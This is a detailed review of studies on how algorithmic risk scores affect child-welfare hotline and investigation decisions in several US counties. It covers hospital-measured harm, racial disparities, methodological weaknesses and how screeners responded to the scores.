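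Among children whose scores the teams could see, the index was 0.050 standard deviations lower than in the control group (90% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.091). For comparison, children in foster care differ from other children in the trial by about 0.5 standard deviations. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, or 0.034 fewer per child (0.003 to 0.065). If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time for the index (*p* = 0.046) and 7% of the time for injuries (*p* = 0.068). Only the index result meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though both are close to it.

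An earlier version of Grimon and Mills's paper reported a larger fall in injury admissions, 29%, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. It used only the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. This restriction was sensible because teams began to see scores for everyone when the trial ended, so children who entered late had only a few months in which a difference could appear. But the researchers had not planned it in advance, and choosing a subsample afterwards can exaggerate a result, even unintentionally. The newest version, dated February 2026, uses all 4,681 children, and its figure of 21% is the one to cite.

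In *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*, Grimon and Mills found that teams investigated high-scoring families about as often with the score as without it. They had presented preliminary evidence halfway through the trial, and a later draft wrongly reported that teams with the score became less likely to investigate these families. The researchers traced the error to 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow meeting where nobody opened the tool, and they corrected it by excluding those children.

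The researchers still had some choice in how to build the index in the newest version, because before the trial they had listed the main hospital outcomes but not how they would combine them. An earlier draft's index had five components instead of six. They tried several other ways of adding up the visits, and all gave results in the same direction, with varying strength. Counting only whether a child ever had each kind of visit, instead of how many, gives a reduction of 0.038 with a standard error of 0.032, which could easily be chance.

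That weaker result makes sense if most of the benefit went to a small number of children who were repeatedly in hospital. Grimon and Mills report that access to the score prevented about two thirds of cases in the worst 1% of the harm index. One per cent of the sample is about 47 children, and the estimated reduction is about 20 cases. Preventing 20 such cases would be well worth the tool's cost of roughly $280,000 over two years, since the researchers estimate that maltreatment costs the public at least $62,500 per child. But because the result depends so heavily on a few dozen children, it could be rather different in another county.

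Two checks make the finding more believable. In 11% of cases in the score group, workers tried to see the score and couldn't, and those children did no better than the control group. The score also had no detectable effect on cancer visits, which maltreatment does not cause, or on less urgent visits. If families had simply become afraid of hospitals, less urgent visits would probably have fallen too.

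### The same number of investigations, of different children

Teams that saw the score investigated about the same share of children as teams that did not, give or take about four percentage points, and did not concentrate on children with high scores. If the score helped, it must have changed which children teams chose to investigate among those with the same score.

The best evidence that seeing the score helps teams identify endangered children comes from the children they screened out. Random assignment meant that the two groups faced the same danger on average at the start. If screened-out children in one group later come to less harm, the team probably investigated more of the endangered children in that group. Among screened-out children, the harm index was 0.060 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score (standard error 0.033). The difference was largest at the top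 of the scale. Screened-out children who scored 20 had an average index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's mean when the score was hidden, and only 0.1 above it when the team could see the score.

Investigators' findings are consistent with this. Investigators recorded an injury in 6% of investigated children in the control group and about 11% in the score group. They had no access to the tool, so the score probably didn't make them search more thoroughly. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to investigate those with fewer recent hospital visits of the relevant kinds than the children they chose not to investigate. This tendency disappeared when teams had the score, although they could not see medical records.

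The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Suppose the 70% of children whom teams screened out were safer than their counterparts in the control group by 0.06 standard deviations. Average risk before screening should be the same in both groups, so the investigated 30% must have started out at greater risk by 0.06 × 0.7 / 0.3, or 0.14 standard deviations. Yet harm across all the children fell by 0.05, which means the investigated children ended up slightly better off than their counterparts. Investigations would have to be very protective to produce that result, which seems unlikely when most of them end without a finding of maltreatment. Both estimates are imprecise, and it is easier to believe that the effects are real but smaller than estimated.

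Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. With the score available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. The researchers take this as a sign that the score saved workers some effort in piecing together the family's history and let them focus more on what had changed and whether it mattered. In the case of the hungry seven-year-old, a team that sees a score of 17 may spend less time counting old referrals and more time asking why nobody was home last night.

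The changes in wording are small, and the researchers chose the word lists. A stronger hint is that nearly all the reduction in harm came from difficult referrals, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, where discussion lasted 15 minutes or more, or where the child had recently been in hospital for a relevant reason. The trial still cannot show whether the score itself helped or whether any prompt to think about family history would have done as well.

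### A model of noisy judgement

Grimon and Mills also give a mathematical account of how a score could help workers who do not simply follow it. Each child has a true risk *r*, which the worker cannot see. The worker forms an impression *m*, which is the true risk plus a random error ε:

*m* = *r* + ε

A sensible worker does not take this impression at face value. If impressions are often wrong, it is safer to stay close to α, the average risk among referred children. The best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

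estimate = (1 − γ)α + γ*m*

γ = V(*r*) / (V(*r*) + V(ε))

V stands for variance, a measure of spread. The weight γ is therefore the share of the variation in workers' impressions that reflects real differences between children. It ranges from 0, when impressions are pure noise and every child gets the average, to 1, when impressions are perfect.

In an invented example, the average risk is 10 and the variances of true risk and of the error are both 4, so γ is 0.5. The worker's impression of a child with a true risk of 14 is also 14, but the worker knows how unreliable impressions are and estimates 12. If the score makes the family's history easier to understand and so reduces the variance of the error to 1, γ rises to 0.8 and the estimate rises to 13.2. The worker then underestimates the risk by 0.8 instead of 2.

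The model assumes that harm equals the square of the underestimate, because large misses are especially dangerous, and that an overestimate causes the child no harm. For this child, harm falls from 4 to 0.64. Across all children, the variance of the worker's mistakes is

V(*r*)V(ε) / (V(*r*) + V(ε))

and average harm is half of that. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.4. Nothing here requires the worker to investigate more families, or to do what the score implies.

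The model also predicts that groups in which true risk varies more will benefit more, because the group average is a worse guide to any one child. Groups whose risk workers overestimate should benefit too, because workers with clearer information about a child rely less on their false assumption about the group. Suppose workers think the average risk among Black children is 12 when it is really 10. If a worker's impression of a Black child matches the child's true risk of 10, the worker's estimate is 11 when γ is 0.5 and 10.4 when γ is 0.8.

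This model is a helpful way to think about the results, but it does not prove much. It assumes that a score reduces noise, which is the point in dispute. It also treats the error as random, so it cannot represent the critics' main worry that a score built from past removals pushes estimates up for poor families in general. And it counts a needless investigation as a waste of the agency's time that does the child no harm, an assumption many parents would disagree with.

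### What the Colorado trial says about race

The agency had recorded only 170 children in the trial as Black, and it had no record of race for 29% of the sample. In the control group, teams investigated Black children 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. The score narrowed the overall gap by an estimated 13 points, but the standard error was 11, so this could be chance.

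Among children with scores below the median, the gap in investigation rates was 43 percentage points when teams did not see the score. Showing the score reduced the gap by 40 points (standard error 18), nearly eliminating it. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score leads teams to reconsider referrals they would otherwise have accepted by habit. This fits the model and is the opposite of what critics of the tools fear.

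The estimate is also fragile. Dividing 170 children between two trial groups and two halves of the score range leaves an average of about 43 per cell. The analysis that the researchers registered in advance used the whole scale from 1 to 20 instead of splitting scores at the median, and it gives an estimate of 23 points with a standard error of 20. Adding race data from hospital records also cuts the estimate to about 22 points. Both of these smaller estimates could be due to chance. The researchers found no clear increase in harm among the Black children whom teams now left alone, but with so few children they would have detected only a very large increase.

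Gaps in later harm also narrowed. The estimated reductions were 62% for Black children, 82% for Hispanic children, 80% for girls and 55% for children in families on food stamps, though none is statistically significant. These estimates are evidence against the score having made inequality much worse in this county, which is 92% white and richer than average. We can learn little from them about a city where a large share of referred families are Black.

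### Errors and ties in the Colorado trial

In the first months, a software error overwrote the random assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped. The attempted repair moved 80 children from the control group to the score group. It also assigned siblings without a recorded mother one by one, although a single sibling in the score group was enough to put the whole family there. Three such siblings therefore had a 1 in 8 chance of ending up in the control group instead of 1 in 2. Grimon and Mills corrected for family size in these cases. They also recalculated the result on the unfavourable assumption that none of the children who changed groups had any relevant hospital visits, and harm still fell, by 0.041 standard deviations (*p* = 0.10).

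The trial had ties to the tool's developers. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, Rhema Vaithianathan's group in Auckland, built the tool and gave the researchers the scores and random assignments. The evaluation is also part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who both helped build Allegheny's tool. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, and a Princeton University health centre funded the project. The outcome data came from the state's hospital association, which had no obvious stake in the result. The ties to the developers seem less worrying than how close the main results are to the 5% significance threshold. Having an independent team repeat the trial elsewhere would help with both concerns.

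### Douglas County

An earlier Colorado trial used a similar tool from the same developers. Douglas County introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Like the other Colorado tool, it helps workers decide which referrals to investigate, but it draws on public welfare eligibility records as well as child welfare data. The Centre's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) reports that the developers had checked the tool's scores against severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents at least 60 days after a referral, and that they left the evaluation to others.

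Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman carried out the study. Their 2022 paper, as Grimon and Mills summarise it, found that teams with the tool spent slightly less time on discussion and that investigation rates changed somewhat. It could not establish whether children were safer. The pandemic disrupted the study, and the way the tool was assigned made long-term effects hard to detect.

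Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomised by team and day, not by family, so on a given day a team had the tool for all its referrals or for none. Workers didn't have to switch back and forth within a meeting, and what they learned from one family's score was less likely to influence the next discussion. But a family referred again on another day got a new random assignment. With even odds, half of all families referred twice would have had one discussion with the score and one without. Comparing children's health a year later therefore means comparing two groups that have both had some exposure to the tool.

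In the larger trial each household kept its assignment, which avoids this problem, but the same team could discuss scored and unscored families on the same morning. Scored families might then take the team's attention away from control families, so Grimon and Mills checked whether control families did worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign that they did.

The Douglas County trial therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the hospital results. It suggests that a score can modestly change what happens in the meeting, and recordings of those meetings show in more detail how workers used the scores.

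### Northampton County

The newest trial tested a risk score at a later, more consequential stage. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which child protection cases need closer scrutiny. The supervisors had the standard records for every case and also a risk score for a random selection of cases.

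In this trial, when supervisors could see the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care and more received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues conclude that scores can improve targeting while leaving the decision to people. The paper is still in peer review, and Baron lists it as "revise and resubmit", which means a journal has asked for changes before deciding whether to publish it.

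The fall in referrals is welcome, but it is an imperfect measure of success when removals have gone up, because a neighbour or teacher has less occasion to report parents whose child is in foster care. For example, if 30 of 100 high-scoring children would be referred again within a year, and supervisors place ten more of the 100 in foster care, including three of those 30, the count drops to 27. Those three children may well be safer, but the referral count does not capture the effect on the other seven, who have also lost their homes.

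Families that receive services see more professionals, and professionals make most referrals, so one might have expected the extra services to raise referrals. If referrals fell even among families whose children stayed at home, that would be good evidence that the services helped. A fall mainly among children in foster care would be much harder to interpret.

More removals among children with the highest scores do not show that supervisors chose correctly either. The scores in Allegheny and Colorado estimate the chance of removal. If Northampton's does too, supervisors who remove more high-scoring children make its predictions more accurate, whether or not the score is a good guide to danger. The Colorado researchers avoided this problem by using hospital data to measure harm. Whether Northampton's extra placements helped depends on how foster care affects children whom supervisors would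 have left at home without the score.

Baron and colleagues find no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes, which is consistent with the Colorado findings. But the trial may have included too few children to detect a difference, especially among the highest scorers, where a difference would matter most but who are a small part of the sample.

### Why the results differ

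| County | Decision | Who saw the score | What changed in decisions | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Colorado county | Whether to investigate | Teams of about five | Same number of investigations, apparently of children in more danger | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment |
| Douglas | Whether to investigate | Screening teams | Slightly shorter discussions, some change in investigation rates | Unclear |
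| Northampton | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Supervisors | More foster care and services for the highest scorers | Fewer later referrals |

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that the workers had different powers. A Colorado team could send an investigator, offer voluntary help or do nothing. It could not remove a child, and the investigator who might eventually ask a court to do so had no access to the tool. Northampton's supervisors saw the score when they were deciding whether to scrutinise an existing case more closely, so the same score could have larger consequences there.

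The law also limits how much a score can affect screening. Colorado's teams cannot investigate unless the current allegation meets the legal standard, however long the family's history, and they must investigate some allegations whatever the score. This may be why high scores did not lead to more investigations. Once an allegation has met that standard, the family's history can matter more. If the hungry boy scores 19, the screening team still has to decide whether what the teacher saw amounts to neglect, but a supervisor reviewing his case can treat the score as a reason to look more closely at everything that follows.

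Group discussion could also affect how workers used the score. A Colorado worker who wanted to follow it had to persuade the rest of the team, who had just heard the caller's account. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams used the tool more equitably, but they could not tell whether larger teams also prevented more harm, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random.

Allegheny County does not show its score to investigators or any later caseworker. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the score therefore cannot influence decisions to open a case or remove a child. In Northampton, more high-scoring children went into foster care when supervisors of child protection cases could see a score, which suggests that withholding the score makes a difference.

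The Colorado trial's estimate is too imprecise to show whether a score at the hotline has a weaker version of the same effect. In the control group, 3.5% of children entered foster care at some point. With the score, the estimated rate was 0.3 percentage points higher (95% interval about −1.2 to +1.7). That range includes both no effect on removals and a relative increase of nearly half.

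## Before-and-after studies: working systems in Allegheny County and elsewhere

Allegheny County gave the AFST to all its hotline staff at once, in August 2016, so there was no randomly chosen control group. Researchers have instead compared the county's decisions before and after that date. Their data cover tens of thousands of referrals, about half of them involving Black children, whereas the large Colorado trial had only 170 Black children. But other things changed in the county in the same years, and their effects are hard to separate from the tool's.

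### How unequal decisions are without a score

To tell whether a score makes racial disparities worse, we need to know how large they are when workers decide without one. Jason Baron, who also worked on the Northampton trial, measured this in Michigan with Joseph Doyle and other colleagues in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2024). Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Baron's team found calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If 40 in every 1,000 calls about white children led to foster care, about 62 in every 1,000 calls about Black children at the same risk would.

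This is an unwarranted disparity, a difference in treatment between children who face the same danger. To measure it, Baron and Doyle's team treated a new investigation within six months as the sign of maltreatment and estimated how often removed children would have had one if they had stayed at home. This measure may be biased. If people report Black families more readily, some safe Black children will look endangered, and the true disparity will be larger than the estimate.

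Eiermann (2024) reports in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* that the team traced 81% of the Michigan disparity to investigators' decisions, which come after the hotline call, and 19% to hotline screening. If Allegheny is similar, a hotline tool can do little about most of the disparity.

### Comparing two changes

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 Allegheny referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 in which the screener could choose whether to investigate. They counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as White if it listed a White child and no Black children. Before the AFST, workers screened in Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than White referrals. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the allegations, the callers, the children's ages and the families' histories, the gap was 6.4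 points.

They estimated the tool's effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

effect on the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (White rate after − White rate before)

After screeners began using the tool, the share of referrals they accepted fell by 4.0 percentage points for Black referrals and 0.7 points for White ones. The change for White referrals estimates the effect of other factors that would have affected both groups, such as a busier hotline. Subtracting it leaves a 3.3-point reduction in the gap between the groups, or 31% of the original gap. The adjusted gap fell by 3.1 points, or nearly half.

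In most studies of this kind, one group gets a new policy and the other does not. Here both groups got it, so the method can only show whether the tool affected them differently. It also assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two rates would have risen and fallen together without the tool. Researchers cannot check this directly, so they usually test whether the rates moved together beforehand. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016, although their quarterly figures are noisy.

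The yearly figures are clearer and a little less encouraging, because the gap dropped sharply in 2016 but then widened again. It stayed narrower among families scoring 18 to 20, where it fell by 6.0 points, or about two thirds. (The researchers recalculated old scores with the newest version of the model to make them comparable.) The county's default is to investigate most of these families, which suggests that the default had more effect than the displayed score. Coincidence is also less likely, because any other explanation would have to apply mainly to high-scoring families.

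Rittenhouse and colleagues used a version of the Michigan method to estimate that the unwarranted disparity in screening fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. They can give only a range because the county did not assign referrals to screeners at random. Even after that drop, Black children were still noticeably more likely to be investigated than White children in equal danger.

### From investigations to removals

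For removals, the researchers could also compare abuse referrals with other referrals. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse whatever the score, so the tool could not influence which of them were investigated. If the racial gap in removals had narrowed as much after abuse referrals as after the others, something other than the tool would probably have been responsible.

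Between 2015 and 2019, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.86 points among referrals that screeners could turn away and by 0.22 points among abuse referrals. The difference between these declines is 1.64 points, or 1.7 points after adjusting for the season, the year and the details of the referrals. The adjusted difference equals 48% of the earlier gap.

That estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to a fall of about 3.5 points. The estimate is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

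The estimated effect also looks too large to have come from the change in screening. Investigators do not see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit. About 9% of investigated referrals led to a removal within three months. If the county investigated 3.3 fewer of every 100 Black referrals, and those families were typical, removals would fall by about 0.3 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the tool changed the mix of investigations to include more White children at high risk of removal, or fewer Black children at high risk. This could explain a larger effect, since the changes were greatest among high scorers, but it seems more likely that the true figure is well below 1.7.

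Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan developed the AFST, so they have a stake in the results. They disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consulting company.

### What else changed in 2016

The county also commissioned two evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, who had not built the tool. The first, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend line to the months before a change and tests whether the level or slope differs afterwards. The share of children screened in had been falling before the AFST, and the fall largely stopped once the tool was in use.

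This creates a problem for the later study. Before the tool, screening rates were falling faster for Black children than for white children. If that had continued, the gap would have narrowed even without the tool. The trend may have been temporary, since it covers only 19 months and the longer series that Rittenhouse and colleagues used shows no steady narrowing. Even so, the parallel-trends assumption rules out this kind of difference.

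The county also changed other rules when it brought in the tool. Workers previously had to visit every home with a child under seven before screening out a referral. The county lowered that age to four, and began to require visits to home-schooled children and to families with at least four referrals in two years and no investigation. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for their supervisors, started recommending decisions themselves. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the tool's timing was unrelated to any other change in screening, but the earlier evaluation contradicts this. Allegheny's before-and-after results are therefore best read as the combined effect of the tool and the new rules.

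Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also examined whether screeners were choosing the right families to investigate. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action, or if someone referred the child again within two months. Accuracy rose when the tool was introduced, then fell part of the way back. For Black children, it fell back so far that there was no significant overall gain. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly worse, mainly for children aged four to six. Automatic home visits for that age group had just ended, which is a more obvious explanation than the score.

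The second evaluation compared the same early period with October 2019 to March 2021, after the county had replaced the original model. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a summary published in 2023, reports that screeners investigated low-risk children less often and high-risk children substantially more often, and that the overall investigation rate rose by 2 percentage points. The share of investigated children whose families had a case opened fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% after abuse referrals, and the county sensibly attributes the decline to other policy changes. Repeat referrals became less common for all but the highest-risk children, but more common after abuse referrals.

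The county's claims about race in that summary are stronger than its evidence. It reports that the racial gap in removals disappeared and the gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but in its own table only the narrowing of the gap in case openings is statistically significant. About a year of the 17-month follow-up also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted child protection work generally.

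Allegheny County sees "striking alignment" between these figures, the Colorado trial and a 2023 draft of the paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues. In that draft, the removal gap fell by 73%, a statistically significant result. The published paper's estimate of 48% is smaller and less certain. The studies agree on the direction of the change but give little reason for confidence about its size.

### Did screeners become more consistent?

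The county had hoped that the tool would make screeners more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince looked at the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the change. After adjusting for differences in their cases, they found no significant change in how much the screeners varied in accuracy or in how often they screened referrals in. With only 11 screeners, they could have missed a fairly large improvement.

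Rittenhouse and colleagues reached a more favourable result with 29 screeners. They calculated each screener's gap between Black and White referrals and found that the variance in these gaps was 4.7 times as large before the tool arrived as it was afterwards.

Both results could be right, because screeners might become more alike in how they treat the two groups while still differing in how strict they are overall. But the second analysis included any screener with at least 20 referrals in each period. For a screener with ten Black and ten White referrals, the gap between the groups has a standard error of about 22 percentage points from chance alone. A few such screeners could produce very wide gaps in the early data, and the spread would shrink if they handled more calls later. The stricter threshold in the 2019 evaluation reduces this problem but leaves out most of the staff. Neither study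 establishes whether the tool made screeners more consistent.

### Did the gap close at white families' expense?

In 2019 the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group, objected that Allegheny County had narrowed its racial gap by treating white families more harshly. It quoted the county, which attributed the change to a slight fall in investigations of Black children and a rise in the number of white children whose families had cases opened. NCCPR argues that investigations are themselves traumatic and that the remedy for disparity is to treat Black families more like white ones.

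The objection fits the early data on case openings, but not investigations as a whole over the longer period. The share of White referrals that led to an investigation barely changed, while the Black share fell by 4 percentage points. The removal figures don't support the objection either. Removals after White referrals rose by about half a point between 2015 and 2019, but they rose by the same amount after White abuse referrals, which the tool could not affect. Removals fell by about 1.4 points after Black referrals that screeners could turn away.

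Rittenhouse and colleagues report error rates, which provide a further check. They count a miss when screeners turn away a referral and a child named in it enters foster care within six months. They define false alarms in two ways, because an investigation can help a family even if no child is removed.

| Per 1,000 referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
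| Screened out, but a child entered care within six months | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Screened in, but no child entered care within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Screened in, but no allegation substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

False alarms among White referrals fell on both definitions, which suggests that the county did not close the gap by needlessly investigating more White families. Misses fell by 22% for White referrals and 11% for Black ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool brought in White children whom screeners had been overlooking. But the percentages exaggerate the contrast, because misses were twice as common among Black referrals to begin with. The absolute declines were almost identical, at 3.3 fewer misses per 1,000 referrals for White children and 3.2 for Black children.

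NCCPR's argument is stronger for families with the highest scores. Screeners investigated more of these families after they began using the tool, and the number of investigations that did not lead to foster care rose for both racial groups. False alarms fell even among these families when measured by substantiation. Which measure is fairer depends on whether an investigation that confirms neglect but leaves the child at home helps the family, and the study has no data on that.

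For every family in the table, these error rates also treat a removal as proof that a child was in danger, even though the tool can influence later removals. A child whose referral the county has screened out will usually enter care only if somebody calls again and a screener, who now has a score, accepts the second call. The before-and-after comparison also makes no allowance for trends. However, false alarms rose among abuse referrals over the same years, so a general change in the county's practice does not easily explain the fall elsewhere.

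NCCPR also notes that the county removed about 1,200 children in 2017, the tool's first full year, compared with about 1,000 in a typical year and 1,019 in 2018. One high year is weak evidence against the tool, particularly as the group says it does not know the cause. NCCPR also argues that investigators know the AFST exists, even if they never see a score, and may hesitate to close a case that an algorithm probably sent them. That could inflate the accuracy figures in the 2019 evaluation. But investigators also knew about the tool when they visited Black families, and accuracy showed no lasting gain for Black children.

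### Morning meetings and afternoon meetings

In another large county in the western United States, screening teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers began using a risk score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, the county's computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study the score's effects. Their data contain 129,479 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child on one referral.

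Haim and Vaithianathan report small effects. When teams could see the score, they screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of those they accepted to alternative response, the milder track. Their overall screen-in rate was 3.6 percentage points lower before any adjustment. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though teams opened the tool more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned from the tool or learned to ignore it.

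How the county displayed the score may also have mattered. The screen showed a colour from green to red, and the researchers compared referrals just above and just below each boundary between colours, which had nearly the same underlying risk. Referrals just over the boundary from orange to red were more likely to lead to an investigation, but most of the other boundaries made no difference. This is limited evidence that a warning can influence workers separately from the risk it represents, and it fits the Allegheny finding that most of the change came where the default applied.

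The study is weaker than its size suggests. Its abstract describes a difference-in-differences design with about 130,000 observations, but the main estimates use either 6,845 records or about 22,800. The paper acknowledges that it could not produce a difference-in-differences estimate, because unreliable timestamps made it impossible to tell morning from afternoon meetings before the tool arrived. It therefore compares mornings and afternoons only after the change. In that period, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. Morning teams may always have been stricter, or may have heard more serious allegations, and without the earlier data nobody can separate these differences from the effect of the score. Vaithianathan's research group also builds tools of this kind. The result is best treated as a hint that a score without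 a default can lose its influence.

### Scores used during investigations

Other agencies have used scores during investigations, the stage where most of Michigan's unwarranted disparity arose. The most common of these tools is Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance that the agency will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. A score above 50% usually leads the caseworker to review the evidence in depth, and a supervisor then reviews the file independently.

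Eiermann studied just over a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states. The counties adopted such tools between 2016 and 2019, and all but five used Eckerd's. Eiermann matched children investigated in the year after their county adopted a tool with similar children investigated in the same county the year before, who were of the same race and sex and had the same maltreatment history. He then compared how often investigators confirmed maltreatment in the two groups.

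Confirmations fell by 0.8 percentage points overall, from a base of roughly 20%. They fell by 1.2 points for Hispanic children, 0.8 points for Black children and 0.5 points for white children, though the fall for white children was not statistically significant. Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced intervention among minorities, but the estimates for Black and white children are too close to tell apart, since each has a standard error of 0.3 points. The result for Black children also disappeared when Eiermann excluded the first two months after a tool's adoption and the last two months of the follow-up year.

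Among the 10% of children at highest risk, confirmations rose by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family receiving public assistance. Eiermann therefore argues that the tools may reduce racial inequality while directing more intervention at poor families. Studies that examine only race would not detect any such increase.

The numbers behind it are not very consistent, however. Eiermann had no access to the companies' scores, so he built substitutes from national records of maltreatment investigations and divided the children into ten equal groups by risk. The effects in the ten groups average out to an increase of about 0.3 points, while the overall estimate is a decrease of 0.8. This discrepancy could arise partly because Eiermann matched the children separately for each analysis, but it suggests that the results depend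 heavily on how the matching was done. The study also has no comparison counties without a tool, so a nationwide shift in practice could look like an effect of adopting one.

These tools were supposed to prevent repeated maltreatment, and there is no sign that they did. Children investigated after adoption were 1.3 percentage points more likely to have maltreatment confirmed again within a year. Eiermann repeated the analysis with a false adoption date one year earlier and found the same increase, so the tools probably did not cause it. According to Eiermann, an earlier study of the Eckerd system by Parker and colleagues (2022) also found no reduction in repeat involvement with the agency. Haim and Vaithianathan add that its results varied between counties in the same state, with more investigations of poorer families in some and narrower disparities in others.

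## Recordings, case records and interviews: how workers use the scores

Comparing decisions made with and without a score can show that decisions changed, but it shows little about how workers used the score. Researchers have therefore recorded meetings and sat beside screeners. A software fault in Allegheny County also gave them an unplanned test of what happens when the score is wrong.

### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

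During the Douglas County trial, the agency videotaped 52 screening meetings. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed the 41 recordings that saved properly, which cover 207 referrals. Only some teams had the tool. They were told to review the family's history and the caller's report, reach a view, and only then open the score. A referral took about 12 minutes on average, and the longest took 40.

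When the score agreed with the team's view, workers said so and moved on. One remarked that a low score "sounds about right". The researchers never saw a team question a score that supported its decision.

Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and a team stuck on a complicated referral got an 8 and found it no help. These scores were more informative than the workers assumed. At the time, children in Douglas County with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, so an 8 indicated a low risk. Even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance. The screen also displayed the percentage, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

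Workers paid most attention to scores that surprised them, and usually explained them away. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old history or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did not use the current report, and the teams often knew which adults the child really lived with and whether a social worker was already visiting. But several workers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although this tool did not use criminal records.

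One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 that alleged physical neglect and poor supervision of a boy. A worker pointed out that nothing in the report suggested he was malnourished, that he had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and that he had eventually got home from school. Another team screened out a referral with the same score because the family's history and the parents' substance use were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Both teams may have been right, but they found these reasons to discount the score after deciding, and no team looked for similar reasons to doubt a score it agreed with.

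Only two decisions changed because of a score, both from screening out to investigating. In one, the referral alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a worker returned to the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, and reminded the others that the report had not ruled out abuse. The other referral alleged sexual abuse, and the team had screened it out because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said "I don't feel comfortable", and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to investigate the two together.

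Only some of the 207 referrals came with a score, so the share of scored referrals where the decision changed is higher than two in 207, though probably no more than a few per cent. In a county with thousands of referrals a year, that could still mean dozens of extra investigations.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and decisions across the referrals (a logistic regression coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04). This is weaker evidence than the transcripts. With so few referrals, the estimate is consistent with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by about 60% or raising them by about 80%. The workers also knew that researchers were watching, and the tool was new to them, so with practice they might have come to trust it more or stopped using it.

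### When the software showed the wrong score

The transcripts don't show whether teams were right to discount a score, but a software fault in Allegheny allows a partial test. Until February 2019, the system sometimes read a zero where a family's records had another value, so the model could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the correct records themselves.

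*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the scores the model should have produced. Most were the same or close, but some fell on the wrong side of 18, the threshold at which the screen displayed a "mandatory screen-in" that only a supervisor could override.

Staff investigated 66% of all the referrals that carried this flag, and 57% of those that a working model would not have flagged. They therefore overrode wrong flags more often than right ones. Some of the wrongly flagged families they investigated were presumably just below the threshold and may have warranted a visit anyway.

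Staff did better when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals in this range and 15% of the others. The extra investigations therefore do not look arbitrary.

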